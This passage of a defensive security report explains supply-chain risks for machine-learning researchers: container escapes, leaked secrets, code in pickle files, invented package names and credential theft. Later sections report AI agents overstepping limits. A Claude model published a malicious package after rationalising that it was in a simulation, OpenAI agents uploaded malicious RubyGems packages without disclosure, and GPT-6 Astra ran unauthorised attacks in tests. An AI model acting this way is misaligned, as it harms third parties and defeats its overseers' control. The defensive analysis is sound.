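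Scanners often get unusual access. For example, people commonly connect Trivy's container to Docker's control socket, which programs use to send Docker commands, so that Trivy can check the images stored on a machine. Code with that connection can tell Docker to start a second container with the host's entire disk attached, which effectively gives the code control of the host.

### What a container keeps separate

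A container has its own file system, its own list of processes and usually its own network address. It shares the host's kernel, the core of the operating system, whereas a virtual machine has its own. Malicious code in a Python virtual environment can read the SSH keys in the researcher's home directory, but the same code in a container with nothing from the host mounted in it cannot.

Most research containers have directories mounted from the host, because an experiment needs data and somewhere to save checkpoints. Code in the container can read those directories with whatever permissions it has there. Mounting the whole home directory is convenient but exposes the user's SSH keys, Git settings and saved logins. Many university clusters use Apptainer, a container program designed for shared machines, which by default mounts the user's home directory and passes in the user's environment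 variables.

Mounting the home directory also lets malware spread between the host and the container. A startup hook that malware left in the host's per-user Python directory can run inside a clean image if the Python versions match, and a malicious image can leave a hook there to run on the host. Apptainer has options to keep the home directory and the host's environment variables out of the container.

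Shared storage increases the damage a malicious image can do. Researchers often give a container that needs one model's weights write access to the group's entire checkpoint directory. Mounting only the project's folder and making the weights read-only takes little effort and limits the damage, but malicious code can still copy those weights out over the network.

Containers usually receive tokens, such as those for downloading a restricted model, as environment variables. According to Park, the October LiteLLM malware copied the environment variables of every process it could read. It also requested the machine's temporary credentials from the cloud provider's metadata service, an internal address that supplies them to rented machines. Containers can often reach this address unless an administrator blocks it, so malicious code may be able to access the cloud account even when the container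 holds no keys.

For people running LiteLLM's proxy in a container, the most valuable secrets were in the container or accessible from it. The malware looked for the address of the proxy's database and tried to read the stored keys for every model provider. The security company Socket cautioned that this shows what the attackers wanted but does not prove that they succeeded against any particular installation, Help Net Security reports.

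Docker's privileged mode removes most of the remaining barriers between a container and its host. A privileged container can use the host's devices, including its disks, and people sometimes turn the mode on to get a driver working. The March LiteLLM malware tried to start privileged containers on every node of a Kubernetes cluster, which would have given it control of the underlying machines.

### Containers with graphics processors

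A container cannot normally use the host's graphics processor. Nvidia's Container Toolkit gives it access by adding the necessary devices and driver files during container setup. Part of the toolkit runs on the host with administrator rights and processes an image that may come from a stranger, so a bug there can let the image's code escape the container.

In July 2025, Wiz disclosed CVE-2025-23266, a flaw in the Nvidia Container Toolkit that it named NVIDIAScape. One of the toolkit's helper programs on the host picked up environment variables that the container image had set. A malicious image could use them to make the helper load a library from the image's own files, and the library's code then ran on the host as administrator. Wiz demonstrated the attack with a three-line Dockerfile. The flaw affected versions up to 1.17.7, and Nvidia fixed it in 1.17.8.

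In September 2024, Wiz disclosed an earlier container escape in the Nvidia Container Toolkit, CVE-2024-0132. A malicious image could exploit the short gap between the toolkit's check of a file and its use of that file to gain access to the host's file system. Nvidia's first fix was incomplete, so the company issued another in February 2025 under a new number, CVE-2025-23359.

On a researcher's own workstation, these flaws matter only if the researcher runs a malicious image. On a server that several customers share, an attacker can rent time, run their own image and break out of the container to reach other customers' data and models. Wiz advised against relying on containers as the only barrier between customers. If each customer has a separate virtual machine, an attacker who escapes the container reaches only their own virtual machine.

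### Secrets inside public images

Images can also leak the credentials of the people who build them. If one build step copies an API key into the image and a later step deletes it, the key remains in the earlier layer, and anyone who downloads the image can extract it. A researcher who publishes an image so that others can reproduce a paper may leak a key this way.

In 2023, Markus Dahlmanns and colleagues at RWTH Aachen University analysed 337,171 images from Docker Hub and thousands of privately run registries. They found secrets in 8.5% of the images, including 52,107 private keys and 3,158 API secrets. They also found about 275,000 servers on the internet that relied on some of these private keys to prove their identity.

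A newer count suggests that AI keys are now a large part of the problem. In December 2025, the security company Flare reported that 10,456 images uploaded to Docker Hub in a single month exposed at least one secret. Almost 4,000 of the exposed keys were for AI model services. This is a count, not a rate, so it doesn't show whether the share of images with secrets has risen since 2023. Flare also found that many developers who noticed a leak removed the secret from the image but did not revoke the key.

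### Hosted notebooks and rented machines

Hosted notebook services such as Google Colab start each session on a temporary machine with common packages already installed. This protects the researcher's laptop well, and deleting the session removes malware that ran there, but anything the researcher connects to the session is still exposed. If a notebook mounts the user's Google Drive, any package it installs can read the files there. Colab requires the user to grant each notebook access to stored secrets separately, but once code in a notebook has fetched a secret, other code in the same Python process can usually read it too.

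University notebook servers may start the software from a clean image each time but keep the user's home directory between sessions. A startup hook in the per-user Python directory then survives every restart, even though the environment looks new.

Companies that rent out GPUs offer templates that combine the name of a container image with a start command, network settings and environment variables. On RunPod, for example, users can publish templates for others. A template that names its image by tag can deliver different software from one week to the next. Naming the image by digest fixes its contents, but many start commands also install packages or download code, which the digest does not cover.

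Researchers who rent a machine also have to trust its owner. Vast.ai is a marketplace where independent owners rent out their hardware, and someone with administrator rights on a host can generally read the files and memory of its containers. A researcher who puts a token in a rented machine's settings should assume that the host's owner could copy it. Using a token that can read only one model, and revoking it after the job, limits the damage. Copied weights can't be revoked, so unreleased weights should go only on hosts whose owners the researcher trusts.

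### Model files that run code

Loading a downloaded model can also run code hidden in the file. Many older checkpoints use pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the objects, and these can include calls to almost any Python function.

PyTorch's `torch.load` function reads pickle files. Since version 2.6, released in January 2025, it has by default accepted only numerical data and a limited set of object types. Older versions offered this restriction as an option, but a flaw (CVE-2025-32434) let a specially made file run code even with the option on. Researchers who turn the restriction off to load an old checkpoint will run any code the file contains.

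Hugging Face, which runs the largest public site for sharing models, scans uploaded pickle files for suspicious instructions. In February 2025, the security company ReversingLabs described two malicious models that the scan had missed. Their pickle data was damaged, which made the scan fail, but Python runs pickle instructions in order, so it would have run the harmful ones before reaching the damage.

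Some model repositories also include Python files that define a new type of model. Hugging Face's Transformers library runs these files only if the user sets the `trust_remote_code` option, as many model pages tell people to do. By default, the library downloads the latest files from the repository's main branch, which the owner can change at any time. Specifying a commit hash as the revision keeps the code the same, much as a digest does for an image.

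Loading weights from a safetensors file cannot run its author's code unless the loading program has a flaw. The file has a header that lists each array's name, type, shape and position, followed by the raw numbers, and it contains no instructions for the loader to carry out. A repository with safetensors weights may still include custom Python code, or pickle files for other parts of the training state. The weights can also encode a model that somebody trained to misbehave.

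Files around the weights can change what a model appears to output. In *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026) left the weights unchanged and altered only the wrapper, the code that prepares prompts and handles responses, and its configuration file. The wrapper contained a hidden marker and changed the model's output only if the marker and the wrapper's own text matched two hashes in the configuration file. They ran the method in fifteen deployments of language and vision-language models. The trigger was easy to detect when it was in just one of the two files, but splitting it between them made it harder to detect with checks that looked at each file separately.

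In the attack by Arif and colleagues, the check on the marker needs a secret key that somebody must supply when the program runs. A researcher who only downloaded the files would not have the key, so the hidden branch would stay inactive. They also assumed that the attacker could not run arbitrary code on the victim's machine. A wrapper written in ordinary Python can run arbitrary code, so an attacker who gets a researcher to run one could steal the researcher's credentials directly.

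## AI agents that install or publish packages

A coding agent is a program that uses a language model to write code and run commands on its user's machine. A researcher who asks one to reproduce a paper may never type an install command, because the agent picks the packages, installs them and retries after errors. The agent normally runs under the researcher's user account, so malicious code in any package it installs can read the researcher's keys and the login credentials that coding agents store on the machine.

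Many agents ask for approval before they run a command, but users can switch this off, and people who approve dozens of installs in a row soon stop reading the requests. Even an attentive user may learn little from a request. For example, `pip install -r requirements.txt` installs every package listed in a file, which the agent may have written itself, but the command doesn't include their names.

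Agents probably also install packages more often, since they may build a new environment for each task, though nobody seems to have published a count. If agents raised a laboratory's fresh installs of a package from 50 to 500 a week, its chance of installing a malicious release that stays up for one hour would rise from about 26% to 95%.

### Package names that models invent

Language models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. If nobody has registered the name, pip reports an error, but if an attacker has, pip installs the attacker's package. Willison (2026) quotes a definition that credits Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation with the term "slopsquatting" for this attack, by analogy with typosquatting. Slopsquatters can find names to register by questioning the models that people use and noting which packages the models invent, whereas typosquatters have to guess how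 people will misspell a name.

Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, made the first large measurement of invented package names. They gave 16 models two sets of prompts for Python and JavaScript code. One set came from popular Stack Overflow questions, and a language model wrote the other from descriptions of widely used packages. The models produced 576,000 code samples. To find the packages each sample needed, they collected any install commands in it and asked the model that wrote it for a list twice, once showing it the code and once showing it the original prompt. They counted a name as invented if it was missing from the lists of packages on PyPI and npm in January 2024.

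The models named 2.23 million packages, of which 19.7% did not exist. They invented 205,474 different names. Nonexistent packages averaged 5.2% for OpenAI's three models, the only commercial ones in the study, and 21.7% for the open models. All the models date from 2023 or early 2024.

Registering a package name that a model invented helps an attacker only if the model produces it again for someone else. Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each one ten more times. The name reappeared in all ten runs for 43% of the prompts and in none for 39%. An attacker can therefore find the names that recur reliably by running the same prompts repeatedly.

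A check for misspellings would also miss most of the invented names. Only 13.4% of the invented Python names were within two characters of a real package's name, and almost half differed by six or more. Another 8.7% were the names of real JavaScript packages that the model had recommended for Python.

Spracklen and colleagues tested several ways to stop models from inventing package names, using two of the open models. Further training on valid answers cut one DeepSeek model's rate of invented names from 16.1% to 2.7%, but the share of problems it solved on a standard coding test fell from 51.4% to 25.3%. Adding the names of relevant real packages to each prompt lowered the rate to 12.2% and required no change to the model.

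### Newer models

Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave five newer models the same prompts in April 2026 and collected 199,840 responses. In November, Churilov checked the package names twice against the live indexes and counted a name as invented only if no package by that name had existed when the model suggested it. The table gives percentages.

| Model | Invented Python names | Invented JavaScript names | Python responses with at least one invented name |
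|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.38 | 2.04 | 4.15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.13 | 1.67 | 5.11 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.64 | 2.74 | 5.88 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 5.51 | 2.93 | 4.68 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.95 | 2.67 | 3.85 |

GPT-5.4-mini looks best in the last column partly because it declined or returned no usable code for 31.5% of all prompts. If 5% of Python responses contain an invented name, a researcher who asks for 20 programs has about a 64% chance of getting at least one response with an invented name. Ordinary questions may carry less risk, since Stack Overflow prompts led to invented names about half as often as prompts written by a language model.

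Across both languages, the five models invented 3.6% to 5.0% of the packages they named. Churilov concludes that the best models of 2026 are level with the commercial models of 2024, and that the open DeepSeek model has caught up with them. The comparison over time is loose because Churilov took package names from install commands and import statements, while Spracklen and colleagues mostly asked the model for a list. They considered import statements unsuitable because these name modules, not packages. Churilov removed the mismatches that a table of about 1,157 common import names could identify, but some rarer ones probably remain.

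Small models that researchers run on their own hardware invent package names much more often. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports hallucination rates in Python of 35.6% for a DeepSeek model with 1.3 billion parameters and 12.6% for one with 6.7 billion. Spracklen and colleagues had measured 13.6% across Python and JavaScript for a 1.3-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, so the rate depends heavily on the counting method.

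Churilov did not test later models such as GPT-6 Astra, or agents that can search the web and look packages up. Such agents should invent fewer names. But a PyPI lookup shows only that somebody has registered a name, so it won't catch an invented name that an attacker has already registered.

### Whether anyone exploits the names

Bar Lanyado, a researcher at Lasso Security, tried the attack harmlessly before either study. Models kept recommending a package called `huggingface-cli`, but that was the name of a command supplied by Hugging Face's `huggingface_hub` package. Lanyado registered an empty package under that name, and it received more than 30,000 downloads in three months. An Alibaba research project included it in its installation instructions.

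There is less evidence of real attacks. Churilov found that within about six months, people had registered 25 of the 2,282 names the models had invented. One package contained malware, and npm removed it. Two were empty, and Churilov did not inspect the other 22. The registry data does not show whether anyone installed the malicious package on a model's advice.

Registrations did not become more common after Churilov accidentally published a list of the names that all five models had invented. The list stayed public from April to November. However, the comparison was too small to detect anything less than a rise from 1% to about 10%.

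The corrected list has 104 names, 88 of them for Python. A single package under one of these names could reach users of all five models. PyPI's security team told Churilov that 41 of the Python names on an earlier version of the list could be registered under its rules.

Models also suggested at least 23 names that once belonged to malicious packages. Churilov calls such names natural targets, but npm has replaced the 13 JavaScript ones with its own placeholders, which leaves ten on PyPI.

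If 4% of the package names that models suggest are invented and somebody registers 1% of those within six months, about one suggestion in 2,500 leads to a newly registered package, and most of those packages may be harmless. The risk for any single install is therefore low today, but it could rise quickly because registration is free and an attacker would choose the names that models repeat most. A waiting period for new releases helps less against this attack than against a hijacked package, because the attacker can register the name months ahead.

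A more reliable precaution is to let an agent install only packages the project already lists, and to have a person check any new package name against the documentation of the tool it is supposed to provide.

### A package that Claude published during a test

Agents have also published malicious packages. In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face during a test, Anthropic searched 141,006 runs of its own cybersecurity tests for similar behaviour. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models got into real organisations' systems. In one, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI.

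The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems before PyPI's security systems removed it automatically. One was a security company's scanner, which routinely installs packages to look for malware. The package stole the company's credentials, and Claude, which had not chosen the company as a target, used them to reach more of its infrastructure.

The test was supposed to have no internet access, and Claude was told so in its prompt, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Early in the run, Claude wrote in its reasoning that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then decided that it was in a simulation, partly because the system clock showed 2026, and did not reconsider.

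Anthropic regards the three incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That fairly describes the open connection, but in this case the model had correctly worked out what the harm would be and then explained away the evidence. Anthropic also says that the lengths to which Claude went to publish the package "fall short of ideal behavior", and that it will train against this. The model ran without the safeguards on Anthropic's public models, which the company says would have blocked the attack.

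### The uploads to RubyGems

RubyGems, the main package index for the programming language Ruby, stopped accepting new accounts for four days in May 2026 because of a flood of malicious packages. In September the non-profit Nightingale Collective attributed the flood to agents run by OpenAI, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Swarm Hacks RubyGems Package Manager*.

Hundreds of the packages in the RubyGems attack had "oai" in their name or author field. The agents had also fetched 49 of the same files as the agents in an attack on a small German wiki, which OpenAI had already acknowledged were its own. In *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, Willison (2026) finds the resemblance to the wiki attack the most convincing evidence that OpenAI's agents were responsible. OpenAI then confirmed that its agents had used RubyGems "to carry out benign tasks and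 retrieve public information".

The information was mostly from UK local government websites and already public. The agents used the index and connected services to reach the internet, so people who install Ruby packages were not the main target. But the agents also tried to steal users' RubyGems publishing keys through a flaw that RubyGems fixed in July. Infosecurity Magazine quotes no comment from OpenAI about that attempt. RubyGems found no evidence that it succeeded, but the report says success can't be ruled out.

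TechRadar's *RubyGems say OpenAI agents responsible for undisclosed swarm attack against its infrastructure* wrongly credits the report to RubyGems. According to Dünya's *OpenAI ajanları sınırı aştı 500'den fazla zararlı paket kaldırıldı*, RubyGems says it cannot prove from its data that AI agents wrote the packages. RubyGems says it removed more than 500 packages, while TechRadar gives a total above 2,000. The larger figure is more plausible, because Nightingale Collective counted 1,397 packages that mention one web service.

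Four months passed between the uploads and the public explanation. Nightingale Collective understood from people in the RubyGems community that OpenAI had never told them its agents were responsible. Willison points out that OpenAI either could not find the attack in its own logs or found it and did not disclose it.

### Tests at the UK AI Security Institute

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured how often models attack software projects without permission. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none. The targets were outside the scope of AISI's security exercise.

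AISI ran the tests in a simulation before Astra's public release, with the classifiers that normally block this activity switched off. The 29.2% figure seems to come from runs with the original instructions. After AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed attacks. Astra often asked for permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval. AISI's main reservation is that Astra may have noticed signs of a simulation and behaved differently as a result.

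OpenAI reports the opposite ranking from its own evaluations, in which Astra stayed within its authorised scope better than earlier models. The two organisations ran different tests. Skill may also explain part of AISI's result, because the count of completed attacks leaves out a weaker model's failed attempts.

Before these simulations, AISI had run tests with a live internet connection. AISI describes 122 runs of seven models on two simulated networks. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol took two unsanctioned actions outside the network in those runs, and that AISI had not told the agents how they could use the internet. A commentator in SecurityBrief UK noted that the attack failed because a person spotted the bad code and refused it. Maintainers of open-source projects do this kind of review every day, often unpaid and in a hurry.

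### Agents that check packages

Agents can also help defenders. Claude helped Callum McMahon, who discovered the LiteLLM malware in March 2026. Willison quotes the transcript, in which Claude confirms that the malicious release is still on PyPI and recommends reporting it to PyPI's security address. McMahon got this confirmation about an hour after the package reached his machine.

Before installing a package, an agent can unpack the wheel without running it, list any startup hooks and compare the files with the project's public source. Few researchers would do this by hand for a package they want to try once. The agent may miss well-hidden code, and a malicious package can include text written to mislead a model that reads it. The reviewing agent should therefore work in a container that holds no credentials. The security company whose scanner ran Claude's package lost its keys because the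 scanner had access to them.

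## Theft of machine learning platform tokens and cloud keys

Most of the malicious packages described so far collected credentials before doing anything else. A Hugging Face token has fewer than 50 characters and an SSH key usually takes up less than four kilobytes, so a program can gather dozens of them and send them out in one web request. By comparison, a model with 70 billion parameters at two bytes each takes up 140 gigabytes and would take about 23 minutes to send at 100 megabytes a second.

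Stolen credentials also remain useful after the victim has deleted the package. CloudSEK, a company that monitors criminals' activity online, says in ITPro's *The LiteLLM supply chain attack this year could be the biggest ever* that thieves "may not need to hack the company again" because they can log in, and that security teams find it harder to spot misuse of a valid login. Wiz saw stolen credentials used this way after the October attack on LiteLLM. According to Help Net Security, the attacker began testing stolen AWS keys about four and a half hours after the theft and checked whether the keys could be used to run models on Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for paid access to AI models. Running models at a victim's expense is known as LLMjacking.

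### The credentials on a research machine

The table gives the usual locations and lifetimes. An organisation's own settings can change both.

| Credential | Where it usually is | How long it lasts | How to cancel it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face token | A file in `~/.cache/huggingface`, or the variable `HF_TOKEN` | Normally until somebody deletes it | Delete it in the account settings |
| Experiment tracker key | `~/.netrc`, for Weights & Biases | Normally until somebody deletes it | Delete it in the account settings |
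| GitHub token | `~/.git-credentials`, the settings of GitHub's command-line tool, or the system's password store | Until its expiry date, if it has one | Revoke it in GitHub's settings |
| Model provider key | Environment variables and `.env` files | Normally until somebody deletes it | Delete it in the provider's console |
| Cloud key | `~/.aws`, `~/.azure` or `~/.config/gcloud` | Hours if temporary, otherwise until somebody deletes it | Delete a long-lived key; block temporary sessions |
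| SSH key | `~/.ssh` | No expiry date | Remove its public half from every server |
| Kubernetes credential | `~/.kube/config`, or a file inside each container | From an hour to no expiry date | Delete the token or remove the account's permissions |
| Coding agent login | The agent's own folder, such as `~/.codex` | Renews itself | End all sessions in the account settings |

Weights & Biases records the settings and results of training runs. A thief with a user's API key can read and alter that user's projects, which may include saved checkpoints. The key is usually stored in `.netrc`, a file where several programs keep passwords, so thieves look for that file even when they aren't after Weights & Biases keys. Willison lists `.netrc` among the files that the March LiteLLM malware read.

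A model provider key lets anyone who has it run models on the owner's account until the owner cancels the key or the account reaches its spending limit. The key may also give access to files the owner has uploaded to the provider. Microsoft (2026) described an attack on LiteLLM gateways in which the attackers' code read the environment variables of the gateway's main process and picked out values with names such as "master" and "API key". The code tried three programs in turn to send the values out, in case the network blocked one.

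A stolen GitHub token can expose private code and, if it has write access, let the thief change it. GitHub's older "classic" tokens grant broad categories of permission across every repository the owner can access, while fine-grained tokens cover only the repositories the owner selects. Logging out of GitHub's command-line tool deletes the local copy of its token but leaves the token valid.

A cloud key gives access to whatever its account's permissions allow, which for a researcher often includes storage and rented GPUs. AWS has long-lived keys and temporary credentials that expire after 15 minutes to 36 hours. An administrator can't delete a single temporary credential and has to add a rule that refuses sessions begun before a certain time. A thief can also use a long-lived key to start a temporary session that keeps working after the key is deleted.

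An SSH key lets its holder log in to every server that lists the key's public half. If the key is stolen, a researcher who used it for a university cluster, a rented machine and GitHub has to remove it from all three. A passphrase encrypts the private key file, which makes a stolen copy much less useful, but malware on the machine may still be able to use a key that the owner has unlocked.

Stolen Kubernetes credentials can let a thief start jobs or read the secrets that other jobs use. Some `~/.kube/config` files identify the user with a certificate. Kubernetes cannot revoke an individual certificate, so the administrator has to remove that user's permissions or replace the authority that signs certificates for the whole cluster. The token inside a running container is usually easier to disable, because on current versions it stops working when the administrator deletes the pod that holds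 the container.

The October LiteLLM malware also looked for the login files of the coding agents Codex, Claude, Gemini and Cursor. These files generally hold a short-lived access token and a longer-lived refresh token that can be used to get new access tokens, so a thief can keep using the owner's subscription after the first one expires.

### A narrow token and a broad one

The damage a thief can do with a stolen token depends on the token's permissions. Suppose a laboratory keeps 30 private repositories of models and data in its Hugging Face organisation, and a researcher needs to download one model to a cluster. Hugging Face's fine-grained tokens can cover a single repository or a whole organisation, so the researcher could create a token that can only read that repository, or reuse one that can write to all 30.

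If malware steals a token that gives read-only access to one repository, the thief can download that repository, including earlier versions of its files, until somebody deletes the token. The laboratory then has to assume that the thief has a copy of the model. Because the thief cannot use the token to change files, colleagues can keep using the organisation's other files.

With a write token, the thief can download everything and add malicious pickle files or custom model code. Colleagues who load the latest version could run the thief's code on their own machines and lose their own tokens. The altered files would appear in the history under the researcher's name.

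Deleting the write token prevents further changes but does not reverse earlier ones. The laboratory has to check the history of all 30 repositories since the theft, restore altered files and warn everyone who downloaded them. If the researcher used the same token for other jobs, deleting it makes those jobs fail.

Hugging Face's general "read" tokens cover every private repository that the owner can read, including those of the owner's organisations. A researcher who wants a token for one repository has to choose the fine-grained type.

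### Microsoft's agent-framework and tokens made on request

Some machines store no cloud key and request a token when they need one. On Azure, Microsoft's cloud, an administrator can give a rented machine an identity with its own permissions. Tokens for that identity work like this:

1. A program on the machine sends a request to the cloud's metadata service and names the Azure service it wants to use, such as storage.
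2. Azure identifies the machine and returns a token for that service without requiring a password.
3. The program presents the token to the storage service, which accepts it until it expires.

Similarly, a GitHub release job can get cloud access by exchanging the identity token it uses for trusted publishing, if the owner of the cloud account has chosen to trust that workflow. Neither method leaves a long-lived key for a thief to copy, but malicious code on the machine or in the job can request access just as any other program there can.

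Read (2026), in *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised*, reports that on 17 November 2026 an attacker published two malicious versions of agent-framework, Microsoft's open-source toolkit for building AI agents. Version 1.26.1 tried to obtain Azure tokens for 12 resources, including storage, machine learning services and Key Vault, where companies keep secrets. It also requested an identity token from Azure DevOps, Microsoft's pipeline service. Version 1.26.2 followed 33 minutes later and added requests for GitHub's identity tokens.

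An early TeamPCP script had already collected credentials from the metadata services of Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds, according to Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks.

The agent-framework code also searched the environment variables of up to 300 other processes for secrets and copied credential files for Azure, pip, npm, Git, Docker and Hugging Face. A startup hook ran the code whenever Python started. Version 1.26.2 used different file names, so a search for the names from 1.26.1 would miss it. Both versions depended on Microsoft's genuine core package, so the framework worked normally.

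Nobody has explained how the attacker got publishing rights. Read found no release numbered 1.26.1 in Microsoft's source repository, and the malicious version came only as a wheel, without the source distribution and matching core package that Microsoft normally publishes at the same time. This suggests the attacker uploaded it directly to PyPI. The attacker still had access after PyPI quarantined 1.26.1, and uploaded 1.26.2. Microsoft closed the source repository as a precaution and could not say at the end of November when it would reopen, according to ETN's *Microsoftin Python-paketista tehtiin Troijan hevonen*.

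The attack was probably small. TechRadar's *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked* reports that the first version was available for 31 minutes and the second for about eight. TechRadar estimated about 150 downloads from the package's average of 287 an hour, but that rate gives about 150 for the first version alone and 187 for both. These estimates assume that every download fetched the newest version.

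The attacker's choice of server further limited the theft. The code tried once to send its data to webhook.site, a public service that developers use to inspect web requests. A free address there accepts at most 100 requests, and Read reports that this one captured no more than 50, though each could still contain working credentials.

### Why new passwords do not cancel old tokens

The security company StepSecurity cautioned, in Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft's official Python agent framework*, that the code only attempted to obtain new tokens. Nobody has confirmed that Azure or GitHub issued any. If they did, replacing the machine's stored secrets would not cancel the new tokens, because services generally check a token's signature and expiry date, neither of which depends on those secrets. Azure tokens for a machine's identity can last up to a day.

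StepSecurity advises teams to review which permissions their machine identities have and which workflows their cloud accounts trust. Removing an identity's permission to read storage should make a stolen storage token useless before it expires, though the change can take minutes to reach every service.

Eric Paulsen of Coder, which sells remote development environments, told Help Net Security that a build system able to request tokens "is itself a credential". The same is true of a rented research machine with its own identity. Until the malicious hook is removed, it can request new tokens each time Python starts, even if the owner has replaced every stored key. IT-Administrator's *Microsoft-Paket auf PyPI stiehlt Zugangsdaten* reports that the agent-framework malware installed nothing outside the package directory, so a rebuilt environment should be free of it.

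### The archive from the March attacks

In August 2026, the security company Hudson Rock published *Largest AI Supply Chain Breach of 2026*, an analysis of a 153-gigabyte archive of stolen data that it traced to the March attack on LiteLLM. The company counted 433,909 files in the archive and linked 118,829 of them to 2,488 company domains. Each of the linked files records the settings and secrets on a pipeline machine. Security researcher Kevin Beaumont confirmed with several affected organisations that the data was genuine.

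Hudson Rock identified owners from values that pipelines set automatically, such as the user's email address and the name of the code server. An email address alone can be misleading. In one record, the email address was from SiriusXM but the server names belonged to AdsWizz, a SiriusXM subsidiary, so Hudson Rock gave the server names more weight.

CloudSEK analysed a separate dataset of about 434,000 files and linked it to more than 2,500 organisations. The Hacker News (2026) reports that CloudSEK ran two separate checks on who owned each file and withheld the result if the checks gave different answers.

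Hudson Rock did not link the other 315,080 files, 73% of the archive, to any company. Many contain passwords and keys with nothing to identify their owners, who therefore can't expect a warning. CloudSEK's total measures exposure, not proven breaches. CloudSEK (2026) also announced that about 434,000 pipelines were linked to the exposure, but it told The Hacker News that this number counts files and thefts, so one pipeline can appear many times.

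The archive's connection to LiteLLM may be weaker than its name suggests. SOCRadar examined 2,188 organisations in CloudSEK's dataset and found that thieves had collected data from 95% of them before 24 March, when the malicious LiteLLM releases appeared. The earliest record dates from 19 March, 18 minutes after the attackers built the malicious version of Trivy. Most of CloudSEK's data therefore probably came from the Trivy attack. Nobody has published the same analysis of Hudson Rock's archive, but it is almost the same size and probably has the same origin. If so, Hudson Rock's co-founder Alon Gal was wrong to attribute more than 430,000 thefts to the 40 minutes he thought the LiteLLM releases were available.

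StepSecurity counted 78,330 distinct secrets from 2,186 organisations in CloudSEK's dataset, or about 36 each. According to SOCRadar's breakdown, thieves took OpenAI keys from 157 of these organisations (7%), AWS access keys from 321 (15%), classic GitHub tokens from 184 and fine-grained GitHub tokens from 50. None of the 12 types that SOCRadar lists is a Hugging Face or experiment tracker token, so the breakdown covers only some of the credentials that machine learning researchers use. The data also comes from pipelines, and a researcher's laptop may hold a different mix.

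Researchers also leak credentials without malware, as with the AI keys that Flare found in public Docker images. GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked secrets, counted 29 million new credentials of all types on public GitHub in 2025, up 34% from 2024, according to a summary by Tech Jack Solutions (2026). It found that 64% of the leaked credentials it had confirmed as working in 2022 still worked.

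Stolen credentials can therefore remain useful for years. On 2 July the FBI warned that criminals were likely to use credentials from the TeamPCP attacks long after the thefts. Gal said in August that the archive was not circulating widely, but SOCRadar saw a broker on Telegram offering more than 150 gigabytes of data from the same attacks.

### Making a stolen credential less useful

Narrow permissions limit what a thief can do with a stolen credential, but they don't protect anything the credential needs to access. If a job uses a token to read a private model, anyone who steals the token can read the model too. Creating a separate token for each machine or project lets the owner cancel one without stopping everything else.

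Short lifetimes limit how long a thief can use a credential. A key that expired after an hour would have been useless to the October attacker, who began testing AWS keys four and a half hours after the theft. A thief who acts at once can still succeed, as at TanStack. A machine that renews its credentials automatically can also keep supplying new ones to malware that is still running.

Hardware can stop a thief from copying a credential. SSH supports keys whose private part stays inside a USB security key, and the owner touches the device to approve each login. Touch approval does not suit jobs that run overnight, and malware can still act through a connection that the owner has already opened. Many services also issue an ordinary token after a hardware login. For example, if a researcher logs in to GitHub with a security key and then authorises the command-line tool, the tool receives a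 token that works without the device.

An administrator can restrict cloud keys to requests from the organisation's own network. A stolen key then won't work from outside that network, but malware on the infected machine can still use it.

GitGuardian (2026) recommends leaving honeytokens on machines. These are fake credentials that alert their owner when somebody tries to use them. A honeytoken reveals a theft only if the thief tries it, which may happen after the thief has already used a real credential.

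### Replacing stolen credentials

For routine replacement, people usually create a new key, install it everywhere and then cancel the old one, so that nothing stops working. After a theft, this order gives the thief time to use the old key to find the new one, as may have happened to Aqua Security. A safer order is:

1. Disconnect the machine from the network without starting Python or pip on it.
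2. From a clean computer, list every credential that code on the machine could have reached. CloudSEK's advice, quoted by CPO Magazine, is to include anything in the memory of the affected process and anything available from the metadata service.
3. Revoke the credentials that can create or read others, such as a cloud administrator's key or an organisation owner's GitHub token, and then the rest.
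4. End open sessions and remove the permissions of any machine identity whose tokens the thief may hold.
5. Look for anything the thief has added, such as new access keys, user accounts, SSH keys or workflows.
6. Rebuild the machine, and only then put new credentials on it.
7. Try the old credentials to confirm that they no longer work.

Revoking credentials first may interrupt a training run, so a team may be tempted to wait. The team can lose less work by saving a checkpoint before it disconnects the machine, but the malware keeps running until then.

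Victims have to rebuild the machine before creating new credentials because malware can remain after the package is removed, as with LiteLLM. Version 0.7.4 of mrmustard, a Python library for simulating quantum optics, stole SSH keys, AWS credentials and Kubernetes settings. According to StepSecurity, it also set up a job that ran every 15 minutes, a hook in the shell's startup files and a Python startup hook.

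The final test can reveal credentials that people mistakenly think they have cancelled. In Help Net Security's *153GB of stolen credentials surface after LiteLLM supply chain attack* (2026), Beaumont says a large American technology company told him it had replaced all its credentials from the March archive. He tested the archived credentials, as the company's rules for outside security researchers allowed, and almost all of them still worked about five months after the theft.

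## From an infected research machine to model weights

A laboratory can replace a stolen cloud key, but it cannot take back a copied model. A malicious package leads to stolen weights only if four things are true:

1. The malicious code runs on one of the laboratory's machines.
2. That machine, or a credential on it, can read the weights.
3. The data can leave.
4. Nobody stops the copying in time.

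The attacks of 2026 met the first condition on thousands of machines. Each condition has its own barriers, none of which is complete.

| What must be true | Barriers | What can still get past them |
|---|---|---|
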